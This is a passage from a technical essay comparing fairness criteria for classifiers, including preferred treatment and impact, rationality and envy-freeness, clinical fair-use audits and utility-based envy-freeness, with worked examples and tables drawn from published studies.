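On all three datasets, when each group had its own unconstrained rule, at least one group would have been better off under the other group's rule. On COMPAS, the white defendants' rule would have labelled more black defendants low risk than their own rule did. Adding the preferred treatment constraint removed this envy and kept accuracy about the same. The preferred impact classifier was more accurate than the parity classifier on every dataset, by a wide margin on the police stops and by less on the other two. On COMPAS, the parity classifier's accuracy was close to that of random guessing.

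The weak result came on Adult, where the method was slightly less accurate than parity when it had to satisfy both preference tests. In theory this cannot happen, because the parity classifier passes both tests and so was one of the solutions available to the method. It has preferred treatment because it applies a single rule to every group, and preferred impact because it matches itself. The result therefore counts against the training method, not the criteria. Zafar and colleagues suspect that the cause is partly a shortage of data, since each group's classifier learns only from that group's records while the parity classifier learns from everyone's. They suggest collecting more data for each group. The ramp and the solver may also contribute.

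The slides give figures for the police stops. Brackets again show the share that the other group's rule would approve.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Black pedestrians predicted unarmed | White pedestrians predicted unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules, no constraint | 74% | 67% (34%) | 12% (22%) |
| Parity | 61% | 50% | 52% |
| Both preference tests | 68% | 78% (76%) | 52% (33%) |

The rule that passes both tests recovers about half of the accuracy that parity gives up, and no group gets less benefit than it would under parity. Without constraints, white pedestrians do worst because police found weapons on 15% of the white people they stopped and 3% of the black people.

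These figures describe an artificial population, and the slides call the exercise a "toy classification task". In the original records, 97% of pedestrians were unarmed, and a classifier trained on them predicted that everyone was. That classifier is 97% accurate and gives both groups the full benefit, so it achieves perfect parity without losing accuracy. Zafar and colleagues discarded most of the unarmed pedestrians to create a balanced sample, in which 83% of the white people and 43% of the black people had weapons. This step is partly responsible for the large gap between the groups, and so for the large loss of accuracy that parity requires.

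### What equal opportunity costs on the same data

The experiments compare the preference tests with demographic parity but not with equal opportunity. They also change the fairness criterion and the use of group membership at once, since only the preference-based classifiers may use it. A separate chapter of Zafar's thesis contains the missing comparison. It reports equal opportunity on COMPAS and on the balanced police data, with and without using race in the decision. The gap is the difference in true positive rates between black and white people, in percentage points.

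| Dataset | No fairness constraint | Equal opportunity, using race | Equal opportunity, not using race |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 66.4%, gap 18 | 65.3%, gap 3 | 60.3%, gap 6 |
| Stop-and-frisk | 75.1%, gap 12 | 74.3%, gap 0 | 70.5%, gap 7 |

On these two datasets, equal opportunity lowers accuracy by about one percentage point when the classifier can use race. If using race is banned, accuracy falls by five or six points and a larger gap between groups remains. The heavy losses that Zafar and colleagues attribute to parity therefore come from demographic parity, which is a stricter standard than equal opportunity. On the police data, equal opportunity with race was about six points more accurate than the rule that passed both preference tests.

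The last comparison is only rough, because the two studies did not use exactly the same features and the preference-based rule had to meet a harder requirement. It had to predict that about half of white pedestrians were unarmed, in a sample where 17% were. But that requirement comes from using demographic parity as the reference policy. If Zafar and colleagues had counted benefit only among qualified people, as their definitions allow, the reference would have been an equal opportunity classifier already within about a point of the best accuracy, and relaxing it with a preference test could have gained very little.

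### Preferred impact without a fixed reference policy

A bank that refuses every applicant satisfies impact parity, because each group gets a benefit of zero. No classifier can give a group less than that, so if this bank's policy is the reference, every classifier satisfies preferred impact, including the one that approved two thirds of the women and none of the men. Such a policy can also be right most of the time. On the Adult dataset, a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone is 75% accurate.

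The definition of preferred impact requires only that the reference policy satisfy impact parity, and many policies do. In the example with 300 men and 300 women, the perfectly accurate pair of rules approves 33% of men and 67% of women. Whether this pair satisfies preferred impact depends on which parity policy the decision maker picks as the reference.

| Reference policy | Approved in each group | Accuracy of the reference | Do the perfect rules pass? |
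|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0% | 50% | Yes |
| Zafar and colleagues' parity rule | 22% | 72% | Yes |
| Separate rules, 100 men and 100 women | 33% | 83% | Yes |
| Separate rules, 200 men and 200 women | 67% | 83% | No, men lose |
| Approve everyone | 100% | 50% | No, both lose |

A natural repair, requiring the reference to be the most accurate policy with impact parity, does not identify a single policy in this example because several tie. Between the third and fourth rows, approving one more person in each group adds one unqualified man and one qualified woman. This adds one error and corrects another, so accuracy stays at 83%. The perfect rules pass only if the reference is the tied policy that approves the fewest people.

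The choice of reference also affects whether the claim about accuracy holds. Zafar writes that classifiers with impact parity are a subset of those with preferred impact, which would make the best preferred impact classifier at least as accurate as any of them. This is true if each classifier is compared with itself, but it can fail if they are all compared with one fixed reference. For example, if the reference approves everyone, the only classifier with preferred impact also approves everyone and is right half the time, while other classifiers with impact parity reach 83% accuracy.

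In their experiments, Zafar and colleagues avoid the problem by using one particular reference, the parity classifier from their earlier training method, which looks for the most accurate single rule with equal selection rates. With this reference the test has a substantial effect, as the rise in group 0's approvals from 16% to 58% shows, but that effect comes from the choice of reference and not from the definition. A bank that had to satisfy preferred impact and could choose its own reference would have an incentive to choose one that approves few people. The test can only constrain the bank if a regulator, or someone else without that incentive, sets the reference first.

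Measuring benefit only among qualified people reduces the problem but does not remove it. A perfect classifier then has a benefit of 100% in every group, so it passes against any reference policy. Whether an imperfect classifier passes can still depend on the reference policy, and a classifier that refuses everyone still satisfies equal opportunity because its true positive rate is zero in every group.

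*Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) proposes a related condition, preference-informed statistical parity, that does not start from a given reference. A classifier may depart from equal selection rates as long as the departures agree with people's individual preferences when compared with some alternative classifier, which only has to exist. This condition needs firm limits on which alternatives count. If any policy with equal selection rates counts and everyone wants to be approved, then every classifier passes, because no one does worse under it than under a policy of refusing everyone.

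### Individuals, and cases where equality is the aim

Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that a group as a whole can prefer its own rule even when some of its members would do better under another group's rule. The thesis gives a variant of the example with men and women in which the men's rule approves 30% of men and the women's rule would approve 10% of them. Men as a group prefer their own rule, but some of the men it rejects would be approved under the women's rule, so they would rather apply as women. Their features place them among the unqualified, so the women's rule would approve them by mistake.

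An individual version of the test would require every member of a group to be content with the group's own rule. If everyone wants approval, that rule would have to approve every member whom any other group's rule would approve, even by mistake. Zafar and colleagues leave the drawbacks of this requirement to future work. Gajane and Pechenizkiy add that people in the same group may disagree about which decision is favourable.

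Preferred impact also may not measure discrimination at all. Zafar's thesis adopts the philosopher Andrew Altman's definition, under which discrimination wrongfully imposes a "relative disadvantage" on people because of their social group. Altman's example is segregation in the American South, which may have held back everyone there but discriminated only against African Americans. Preferred impact cannot make that distinction, because it compares each group with itself under another policy. Zafar answers that a group that gets less than it would under parity loses what it would have gained from an end to discrimination. This explains why it is wrong for a group to fall below the parity reference, but not why a bank that moves from approving half of each group to approving 52% of one and 90% of the other imposes no relative disadvantage on the first.

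Zafar and colleagues accept that parity is sometimes a goal in itself. The thesis mentions diversity schemes, which try to redress past discrimination by bringing groups' success rates closer together. Suppose a university with such a scheme admitted a few more applicants from an excluded group than it had planned, and many more from everyone else. Both groups would prefer this to the planned equal rates, but the university would not achieve the scheme's purpose.

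## The case for accuracy without harm to any group

Zafar and colleagues measure a group's benefit by the favourable decisions it receives, which suits loans better than medicine. A patient who takes a test for lung cancer wants the correct result, whichever it is. Ustun and colleagues therefore count correct decisions instead, so a group benefits from a classifier that makes fewer errors on its members.

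The case for accuracy without harm starts from two principles of medical ethics. Beneficence means doing the best one can for a patient, which proponents interpret as giving each group the most accurate classifier available. Non-maleficence means doing no harm, so a hospital that uses sex, age or ethnicity in its predictions must not make them less accurate for any group. Proponents accept parity as a standard for hiring and sentencing. In medicine, they object that parity can block improvements and that a hospital can reach it by levelling down, which means making worse predictions for the group it serves well.

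### Rationality and envy-freeness

R_z(h) is the share of group z for whom classifier h gives the wrong answer. This is the true error, which covers everyone in the group and not only the people in the training data. Each group z has its own classifier h_z, and h_0 is the pooled classifier, trained on everyone without using group membership. Ustun and colleagues set two conditions:

- **Rationality:** R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h_0) for every group z.
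- **Envy-freeness:** R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h_z′) for every pair of groups z and z′.

The preference gap measures how much a group gains from classifier h compared with another classifier h′. It is the other classifier's error minus the group's own:

Δ_z(h, h′) = R_z(h′) − R_z(h).

If the pooled classifier is wrong for 20% of older women and their own classifier is wrong for 15%, the gap is 5 percentage points. Both conditions require gaps of at least zero. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, but its conditions would then demand the less accurate classifier.)

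The conditions also affect whether patients would choose to reveal their sex. Suppose a patient who doesn't report their sex gets the pooled classifier, and one who misreports it gets the other sex's classifier. If both conditions hold, neither group gets more accurate predictions on average by withholding or misreporting its sex.

Envy-freeness is the same condition as preferred treatment, except that it measures accuracy instead of approvals. Rationality corresponds to preferred impact, but its reference is the pooled classifier, which does not have to satisfy parity. A hospital therefore has less freedom to pick an easy reference, though a carelessly trained pooled classifier would still be easy to beat. Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues study the same comparison in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction* (2022) and assume that developers train both classifiers in good faith.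 They note that the comparison cannot reveal a group that both classifiers serve badly.

### Two groups with opposite patterns

Ustun and colleagues illustrate the case for separate classifiers with an example of 604 people in group A and 600 in group B. Each person has two yes-or-no features, which give four combinations. The table shows how many people have positive and negative labels, and what each classifier predicts.

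| Features | Group A: positive, negative | Group B: positive, negative | A's own classifier | B's own classifier | Pooled classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both absent | 50, 101 | 100, 50 | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| Each of the other three combinations | 101, 50 | 50, 100 | Positive | Negative | Positive |

The features mean opposite things in the two groups. Because A has four more members than B, the pooled classifier follows A's pattern everywhere.

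| Classifier | Error in group A | Error in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 33% | 33% |
| Pooled classifier | 33% | 67% |
| Pooled classifier with equal accuracy | 50% | 50% |

A pooled classifier can be equally accurate for A and B only by following A's pattern for two combinations and B's for the other two, which makes it no more accurate than random guessing. Separate classifiers help B and leave A's predictions unchanged.

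The separate classifiers also have nearly identical accuracy. As in Zafar and colleagues' example with men and women, parity reduces accuracy here only because the classifier is not allowed to use group membership.

A single error rate also doesn't distinguish missed positives from false alarms. In the example, suppose the positive label means that a person is ill. A's own classifier finds 303 of the 353 ill people in A, or 86%, and B's own classifier finds 100 of the 250 in B, or 40%. The groups have equal accuracy, but if a diagnosis leads to treatment, the classifiers are far from equal opportunity. The pooled classifier would find 150 of the ill people in B. Switching B to its own classifier halves its total errors, with 250 fewer false alarms but 50 more missed illnesses. If missing an illness is more than five times as bad as a false alarm, B was better off with the pooled classifier,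 even though the switch satisfies rationality.

### Whether a majority prefers its own classifier

Ustun and colleagues write that their guarantees ensure that most people in each group prefer the classifier they get. Lower average error supports a weaker claim, that most of the people for whom the group's own classifier and the pooled classifier give different answers are better off with the group's own. Suppose a group has 100 members, its own classifier makes 10 errors and the pooled classifier makes 12. If the two disagree about eight people, the group's own is right for five of them and the pooled one for three. The other 92 get the same answer either way.

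*When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) gives each person's benefit a value of 1, 0 or −1 in tasks like this, and the value can easily be 0 for most people. The paper also studies predictions of quantities, such as the length of a hospital stay. For these predictions, even the weaker claim can fail, because a large improvement for one patient can outweigh small losses for many others.

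### The tree procedure

A hospital has two simpler ways to use group membership, and both can cause errors. It could add the group as an input to a single linear classifier. That classifier gives a symptom the same weight in every group, so if the symptom indicates illness in group A and health in group B, the classifier must be wrong for at least one of the four combinations of symptom and group. The hospital could instead train a separate linear classifier for each group. These can classify all four combinations correctly, but the classifier for a small group may learn patterns that appear in the training records only by chance.

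Ustun and colleagues look for a compromise with a tree that separates some groups and keeps others together. With sex and age as attributes, for example, young men, old men and all women might have one classifier each. Rationality and envy-freeness still have to hold for young women and old women separately. The procedure has six steps:

1. Start with the pooled classifier for everyone.
2. At each end of the tree, try splitting people by each attribute not yet used there, provided enough records remain, and train a classifier for each part.
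3. Score each resulting tree by an upper limit on its probability of violating either condition, and keep the one with the lowest score.
4. Repeat until no split is possible, saving the tree at every stage.
5. Test the saved trees on separate records and discard any with a statistically significant violation in any group.
6. From the remaining trees, choose the one that does best on a chosen measure. In the experiments, this was the error of the worst-served group.

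The score in step 3 adds a term for each comparison between a group's own classifier and an alternative:

4 × exp(−n_z × Δ² / 2),

where n_z is the number of training records for the group and Δ is the preference gap measured on them. With a gap of 10 points, a group with 1,000 records adds about 0.03 to the score. A group with 100 records adds 2.4, which is useless as a limit on a probability because it is above 1.

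Step 5 uses McNemar tests, which count only the people for whom one classifier is right and the other wrong. If both classifiers are equally accurate for the group, each should be right for about half of these people. If the alternative is right for far more of them than the other classifier, that is evidence of harm.

The procedure works with any kind of classifier, but Ustun and colleagues recommend minimising the number of errors instead of a smooth substitute. They do this with integer programming, which can take too long in the worst case but often took only minutes in their experiments. If every group's classifier makes as few errors as possible on that group's training records, both conditions hold on those records, because the pooled classifier and the other groups' classifiers were also available choices and so cannot make fewer errors.

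The conditions also have to hold for new people. Ustun and colleagues prove that they do, with probability at least 1 − δ, if every group satisfies

n_z ≥ (64 ln|H| + 4 ln(2|Z|²/δ)) / ε_z² and ε_z > 0.

|H| is the number of classifiers the training method can choose from and |Z| is the number of groups. ε_z is the group's lead, meaning its smallest preference gap on the training records over the pooled classifier and every other group's classifier. A group needs more records when there are more classifiers to choose from, more groups or a smaller lead. Halving the lead quadruples the requirement.

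With a million possible classifiers, four groups, a 95% guarantee and a lead of 10 points, the formula requires about 91,000 records per group. The largest dataset in the paper's experiments has 62,916 records in total. The theorem gives a guarantee when there is enough data, but these experiments have too little for it to certify their classifiers. The theorem also does not cover group A in the earlier example, because A's own classifier is identical to the pooled one and has no lead over it.

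### Results on five datasets

Ustun and colleagues compared the procedure with Zafar and colleagues' training method on data about income, sleep apnea, lung cancer and reoffending. They rebalanced the labels within each group, formed groups from combinations of attributes, and kept a quarter of the records for testing. They counted a violation when a group would do better with the pooled classifier or another group's classifier, based on a McNemar test at the 10% level. Each cell gives the number of violations, followed by the largest accuracy gain of any group over the pooled classifier, in percentage points.

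| Dataset and number of groups | Zafar and colleagues' method, split by one attribute | Zafar and colleagues' method, split by all attributes | Tree procedure, minimising errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 12 | 2; 2.9 | 3; 12.6 | 0; 10.0 |
| Sleep apnea, 6 | 0; 2.3 | 0; 11.0 | 0; 30.8 |
| Any rearrest, 6 | 0; 9.0 | 2; 10.3 | 0; 2.2 |
| Lung cancer, 4 | 1; 0.4 | 1; 0.9 | 0; 2.8 |
| Violent rearrest, 6 | 1; 9.3 | 1; 13.6 | 0; 14.4 |

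The tree procedure had no violations, while Zafar and colleagues' method had four with one attribute and seven with all attributes. This comparison is based on accuracy, although Zafar and colleagues designed their method to protect approval rates.

The advantage also seems to come more from minimising errors directly than from the tree. Ustun and colleagues ran the tree procedure with logistic regression too, and it had five violations across the datasets. Separate logistic regressions for each group, with no fairness constraint, had the same number.

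Avoiding harm sometimes meant smaller gains. In predicting any rearrest, the largest gain for any group was 2.2 points with the tree procedure and 10.3 points with the method that violated the conditions. The tree procedure also does not aim for equality. Compared with the pooled classifier, it widened the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups on the income and lung cancer datasets and narrowed it on the other three.

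Of the five datasets, only the apnea and cancer data fit the medical argument. The other three are about income or reoffending. A defendant who will reoffend would rather be wrongly labeled low-risk than correctly labeled high-risk, so accuracy is a poor measure of what defendants want.

Harm can go unnoticed in intersectional groups, which combine several attributes. In the income data, when people were split by sex alone, Zafar and colleagues' method left violations in smaller groups that Ustun and colleagues defined by sex, immigration status and marital status. Ustun and colleagues call this "gerrymandering", so they apply both conditions to the smallest groups that the attributes define.

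### Harm that the tests can miss

A tree with no detected violations may still harm someone. The pruning tests assume that a group is unharmed and reject a tree only when the evidence against this is strong. Ustun and colleagues call this an optimistic viewpoint and justify it by noting that the classifiers meet both conditions on the training data. But minimising errors guarantees that result on any training data, even when a classifier has learned only noise, so it is weak evidence about new patients.

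Small groups have the least protection. The final tree for the income data has nine classifiers for 12 groups, which requires 12 tests against the pooled classifier and 96 against other groups' classifiers. To limit false alarms, the procedure divides the 10% significance level among the 108 tests, leaving about 0.09% for each. Suppose a group's own classifier and the pooled one disagree about ten people, and the pooled one is right about all ten. Equally accurate classifiers would produce this result about 0.1% of the time, which is slightly too often to reject the tree.

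Ustun and colleagues mention a reversed test, which would allow a separate classifier only when there is enough evidence that it helps. This protects small groups from bad classifiers but leaves them with the pooled one when a separate classifier would have been better.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues study when this stricter kind of test can work. The test starts by assuming that using group membership harms at least one group, then checks for evidence that every group gains at least a minimum amount. Each extra yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups and halves the average number of records in each. With 50,000 records and a minimum gain of one percentage point, no test can reliably handle more than three attributes without further assumptions about the data. With 19 attributes, one record for every person on Earth would not be enough. As a rule of thumb, testing is unreliable when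 there are more groups than records per group.

These are worst-case limits, and an auditor who knows more about the data may do better. But the problem also appears in ordinary data. Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the income data with sex, race and immigration status as inputs. It was 0.2 points more accurate overall than the pooled classifier on separate records, but less accurate for six of the eight groups. The largest loss was 2.8 points, in a group of 667 non-white men. A group of almost 15,000 white men gained 0.4 points, and its size accounts for much of the overall gain.

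Cornelis and colleagues tightened the limits and applied them to predictions of whether intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. Adding age and race to the classifier appeared to help both groups of white patients and harm both groups of non-white patients. The largest apparent loss was 2.2 points, among 696 non-white patients aged 18 to 45. Any test for a minimum gain of 0.2 points would have a worst-case error rate of at least 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. The hospital could not reliably establish that adding age and race helped every group, and Cornelis and colleagues suggest it would probably keep the pooled classifier.

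### Fair-use audits of clinical models

In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2023) use rationality and envy-freeness, which they together call "fair use", to audit any model that uses group membership. An auditor trains one extra model without the group attributes and compares the two models' error rates for each group. Instead of error rates, the auditor can compare other measures, such as how well the models rank patients by risk or how reliable their stated probabilities are.

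The audit matters because developers usually assume that more information can only help. Suriyakumar and colleagues give an example with 101 people in which young men and old women all have a disease, while young women and old men do not. Without age or sex, the best classifier predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 errors. A linear classifier with separate weights for age and sex makes 24 errors, all on young women, for whom the first classifier was always right. The linear classifier assigns a higher risk to being young and to being female, and it cannot represent the fact that the combination does not raise the risk.

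They audited models for six clinical prediction tasks, including sleep apnea, heart disease and death in intensive care. For each task they trained nine models, combining three model types (logistic regression, random forests and neural networks) with three ways of using group membership: a separate input for each attribute, an input for each combination of attributes, and a separate model for each group.

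The standard design in medicine is logistic regression with a separate input for each attribute. It significantly harmed at least one group on four of the six tasks when judged by errors, and on five of the six when judged by either ranking or the reliability of probabilities. These counts are uncertain because the paper's tables do not fully agree with its text. For sleep apnea, the tables list six gains and four violations of rationality among only six groups. The measured losses still support the general finding that this design can harm some groups. In the apnea data, the worst-served group lost 9.6 points of accuracy when the model used age and sex.

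No way of using group membership avoided harm in every dataset. In one dataset of patients with cardiogenic shock, a condition in which the heart cannot pump enough blood, separate models removed every violation produced by the standard design. In another dataset, a separate model increased errors by 10% for HIV-positive patients over 30, who would have received worse predictions after disclosing a sensitive diagnosis.

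In a further study of 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury, a model that used sex and race to predict death was 1.4 points more accurate overall than one that did not. It was 2.7 points less accurate for black men and 1.9 points less accurate for men in the "other" racial category, and both losses were statistically significant. The simplest remedy is to give those two groups the predictions of the model without group attributes. Black women passed the audit because their accuracy rose by 3.5 points, but the model was still wrong for 55.5% of them, which is worse than a coin toss. A model trained only on their records reduced that error by more than 30 points.

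Another proposal, described in *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (2023), is to let patients choose between reporting their group to get a personalised prediction and withholding it to get one from a model that does not need it. The systems are meant to show people the expected gain before they choose, but that gain is estimated for each group, and the estimates are least reliable for small groups. Suriyakumar and colleagues also warn that fair use is "not an individual-level guarantee", since it describes averages.

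### When the algorithm chooses the groups

All these methods require data on people's groups. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, keep rationality and envy-freeness but use an algorithm to form the groups from people's other features. A neural network assigns each person to a group, and each group has its own logistic regression. The algorithm trains them together to maximize how much each group's classifier outperforms the pooled classifier and the other groups' classifiers for that group. In early trials it put most people in one group, so Cai and colleagues added a penalty for unequal group sizes.

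They tested the method on five datasets after removing the sensitive attributes. The table gives average accuracy on four of them, with two groups in each split.

| Dataset | Pooled classifier | Split by one sensitive attribute | Learned groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 81.3% | 80.7% (race) | 83.4% |
| Violent rearrest | 81.4% | 79.9% (race) | 81.9% |
| German credit | 70.7% | 65.9% (sex) | 74.2% |
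| Bank marketing | 88.9% | 88.8% (age) | 90.2% |

Splitting by one sensitive attribute gave lower overall accuracy than the pooled classifier on all four datasets, so accuracy must have fallen for at least one of the two groups. Learned groups gave higher accuracy than both alternatives, but that might be only because a neural network that assigns people to different logistic regressions is a more flexible model than a single logistic regression. A pooled neural network would have been a fairer baseline.

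Cai and colleagues also report no violations on the income data and both rearrest datasets, and write that the other algorithms do not meet this standard. Their comparison leaves out the version of Ustun and colleagues' procedure that minimises errors directly, which had no violations on those datasets either. The two results also measure different things, because Ustun and colleagues looked for harm in six or 12 demographic groups, while Cai and colleagues looked for it in two groups that their algorithm had chosen.

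A guarantee for groups that an algorithm learns does not extend to demographic groups. Suppose the algorithm forms two groups of 100 people, each with 20 members of an ethnic minority.

| In each learned group | Errors with the pooled classifier | Errors with the group's own classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minority members | 2 | 5 |
| 80 other members | 12 | 5 |
| All 100 | 14 | 10 |

Both learned groups gain four points, so rationality holds even though the minority's error rate rises from 10% to 25%. This is the gerrymandering that Ustun and colleagues tried to prevent, and an algorithm without demographic data cannot detect it.

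Cai and colleagues prove that their method can score at least as well on their combined measure of rationality and envy-freeness as a split by demographic group, if the neural network can reproduce those groups from other features. The network is not trained to reproduce them, however. On the data for any rearrest, one learned group had a larger share of non-white men under 45 and the other had a larger share of non-white women aged 25 to 45, so the groups partly followed race, sex and age without matching any of them.

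The algorithm's objective also differs from what people in a group would want. With two groups, the simplified version subtracts three points when a person's own classifier is wrong about them and adds one point when the other group's classifier is wrong about them. The algorithm can therefore raise its score by making each classifier less accurate for people who will never use it, which reduces envy without helping anyone.

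The two conditions are easy to satisfy if an algorithm can choose any groups. It can take the most accurate rule that the available features allow, split people into two groups by whether the rule labels them positive or negative, and give each group a classifier that always predicts that group's label. No other classifier using the same features can be more accurate for either group, so both conditions hold. But the groups only restate the rule's predictions, so "fairness without harm" then means no more than accuracy. To find out whether the rule harms women, older people or an ethnic minority, an auditor still needs the demographic data that the method does not use.

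## The case for measuring people's own utilities

Measuring benefit by counting approvals means assuming that everyone wants approval equally, and measuring it by counting correct decisions means assuming that everyone wants a correct decision. Either assumption can be wrong about a particular person. *Envy-Free Classification* gives the example of a bank that offers Bob a credit card with higher fees than Alice's. Bob may still prefer his own card, because he does not qualify for Alice's or because its rewards suit him better. Comparing only the fees would make Bob look worse off even if he would not swap cards. If benefit is whatever people value, a classifier's designer has to know each person's utility for each possible outcome, which is a number for how much the person values that outcome.

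Utilities are most useful when a decision has more than two possible outcomes. Shah's *Pushing the Limits of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* gives the example of a court that grants bail to black and white defendants at the same rate but sets different average amounts for the two groups. Average utilities can reveal this difference, which does not show up in selection rates.

### Envy between individuals

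Let u(x, y) be the utility that person x gets from outcome y, on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier h may use chance, so h(x) is a lottery over outcomes and u(x, h(x)) is the average utility that x gets from it. *Envy-Free Classification* defines a classifier as envy-free if

u(x, h(x)) ≥ u(x, h(x′)) for every pair of people x and x′.

Both sides of the comparison use x's own utilities, so we don't need to know whether a loan matters more to x than to x′. Unlike preferred treatment, the test compares what people actually receive rather than what they would receive under another group's rule.

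A website can always satisfy the condition by showing each visitor the advertisement they like best, since showing an ad to one person does not use it up. Loans are harder because almost every applicant wants one. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to everyone and a refusal is worth 0. Then u(x, h(x)) is x's chance of getting a loan, and x envies anyone with a higher chance. Avoiding envy therefore requires giving everyone the same chance, whether or not they would repay. A bank that does not use lotteries has to approve everyone or no one.

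In the lending population described earlier, 275 of the 600 applicants would repay. A loan to a randomly chosen applicant loses the bank 0.625 on average, so a bank that had to be envy-free would make the most money by refusing everyone.

Even where tastes differ, a classifier that causes no envy among the people in a company's training records may cause envy among new people. *Envy-Free Classification* proves that limiting this envy may require an enormous sample if the classifier can take any form. With ten features, there could be no envy among more than 500,000 people in the records but, in the worst case, envy in at least one in 25 comparisons across the whole population. A much smaller sample is enough if the company uses a simpler kind of classifier, such as a mixture of a few linear rules.

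### Departures from equal treatment that people prefer

Envy-freeness also ignores qualifications. *Preference-Informed Fairness* illustrates this with a university that assigns computer science students to job interviews. Three equally qualified students each have a different favourite among employers X, Y and Z. A fourth student, with much lower grades, also likes X best. If the university gives the first three their favourite interviews and the fourth none, the fourth envies whoever got X. The assignment is therefore not envy-free, though it does not seem unfair.

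An older standard called individual fairness takes account of qualifications but ignores preferences. It requires people who are similar in relevant respects to receive similar lotteries:

D(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′).

Here d measures how different two people are, and D measures how different their lotteries are. The three qualified students are at distance 0 from one another, so the university must give them all the same lottery. Whatever lottery it chooses, on average only one of the three gets their favourite interview, even though all three could have had theirs.

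Preference-informed individual fairness allows the university to depart from equal treatment when the students themselves prefer it. For every pair x and x′, there must be some alternative lottery q that meets two conditions:

- q is close enough to what x′ receives: D(q, h(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′).
- x likes their actual lottery h(x) at least as much as q.

The assignment passes when the student who gets X is compared with the one who gets Y, because individual fairness would have allowed giving her Y as well, and she prefers X. The fourth student's qualifications are so far from the others' that individual fairness already allows giving that student no interview. Any rule that is individually fair or envy-free also passes this test.

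The relaxation makes no difference for ordinary loans. If everyone wants a loan, x prefers one lottery to another only if it gives a higher chance of approval. Under the two conditions, x's chance can then be at most d(x, x′) lower than x′'s. The same holds with x and x′ swapped, so their chances can differ by at most d(x, x′), which is individual fairness again.

A system can also pass the test without giving people anything they value. Suppose a website can show ads P, Q or R, and all its users value only P. The website earns 1 for each user in group A who sees Q and each user in group B who sees R, where each group is half of its users. It earns nothing if it swaps those ads, and slightly more than 0.5 for showing P to anyone. If all users are similar and the website has to treat them alike, it earns most by showing everyone P. Under the preference-informed test, it can show Q to group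 A and R to group B, so nobody sees an ad they value. This passes because every user finds Q and R equally worthless, so no one envies anyone else.

*Preference-Informed Fairness* suggests also requiring total utility, or even each person's utility, to be at least as high as under some individually fair benchmark. This requirement is preferred impact measured in utilities instead of approvals, and again someone has to choose the benchmark.

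The paper's version for groups, preference-informed statistical parity, considers only alternatives that equalize selection rates without changing decisions about the other group. Suppose each group has 100 members, everyone in the other group wants a loan and gets one, and 40 people in the protected group do not want one. Demographic parity would require the bank to lend to those 40 anyway or to refuse 40 people in the other group. Under the preference-informed version, the bank can lend to exactly the 160 people who want loans. If everyone wanted a loan, the condition would require only that the protected group's selection rate be at least as high as the other group's.

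### Group envy-freeness and group equitability

Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah, in *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*, apply envy to groups by taking averages. Shah gives the reason: a bank or court will inevitably disappoint some people, so ruling out all individual envy asks too much. For two groups G and H, with x standing for members of G and x′ for members of H, they define two conditions:

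- **Group envy-freeness of G towards H:** average of u(x, h(x)) ≥ average of u(x, h(x′)).
- **Group equitability:** average of u(x, h(x)) = average of u(x′, h(x′)).

Group envy-freeness uses only the utilities of people in G, and a designer can require it in one direction or both. Group equitability compares the satisfaction of the two groups. Ben-Porat and colleagues independently proposed the same condition and called it welfare-equalizing fairness.

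Suppose a job site shows each visitor an ad for either office work or warehouse work. In group G, 80 of 100 people value only the office ad and 20 value only the warehouse ad. In group H, 50 of 100 people value only the office ad and 50 value only the warehouse ad. The site shows the office ad to everyone in G and the warehouse ad to everyone in H.

| | Average utility from own group's ads | Average utility from other group's ads |
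|---|---|---|
| Group G | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Group H | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither group envies the other, but the site fails group equitability because 0.8 does not equal 0.5. Individual envy is widespread, since 20 people in G and 50 in H would rather have seen the other ad.

Group averages require comparing different people's utilities, which individual envy-freeness avoids. If one member of G gains and another loses, the average depends on how their utilities compare. Hossain and colleagues handle this by scaling each person's utilities to add up to 1 across all outcomes. When the only outcomes are a loan with positive utility and a refusal with zero utility, the scaling gives every loan a utility of 1. Measuring people's utilities then adds nothing, because someone who needs the money for an operation counts the same as someone who wants a newer car.

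Working with groups makes it easier to extend a guarantee from training records to new people. The number of records that Hossain and colleagues require grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs of groups, so a designer can check very many pairs. The guarantee is weak for small groups, however, because it limits the error in average envy multiplied by the pair's share of the data. If a pair accounts for 1% of the data, a limit of 0.01 allows average envy to be wrong by 1, the whole scale.

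### A classifier that recognises the other group

Hossain and colleagues object that a decision maker can satisfy preferred treatment while being plainly unfair. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for loans, everyone wants one, and the two groups are equally deserving. The bank trains one rule for each sex:

- The women's rule refuses everyone.
- The men's rule works out from an applicant's other features whether the applicant is a man. It approves men and refuses women.

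The bank approves every man and no woman. Preferred treatment compares how many women would be approved under the men's rule and under their own. Both rules would approve none, so women have no reason to prefer the men's rule. Men are better off with their own rule, so the bank satisfies preferred treatment.

The men's rule can separate men from women without a column for sex if it uses something like the browsing histories mentioned earlier. If the features revealed nothing about sex, it could not separate them and would have to approve both. The objection is therefore strongest where the data are detailed.

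The same thing can happen without any intention to discriminate. In Zafar and colleagues' example, the men's rule rejected every woman and the women's rule rejected every man, so neither group could envy the other's rule. Both rules happened to be accurate, but swapping them would still have shown no envy if the men's rule had also rejected most qualified men.

Envy-freeness as Ustun and colleagues define it has the same weakness, since the men's rule is wrong about deserving women just as often as the women's rule is. But both papers pair their envy test with another condition. Refusing all women fails preferred impact if the reference policy approves any of them, and it fails rationality if the pooled classifier is more accurate for women. The objection defeats the envy tests on their own, so protection against such a rule comes mostly from the other condition.

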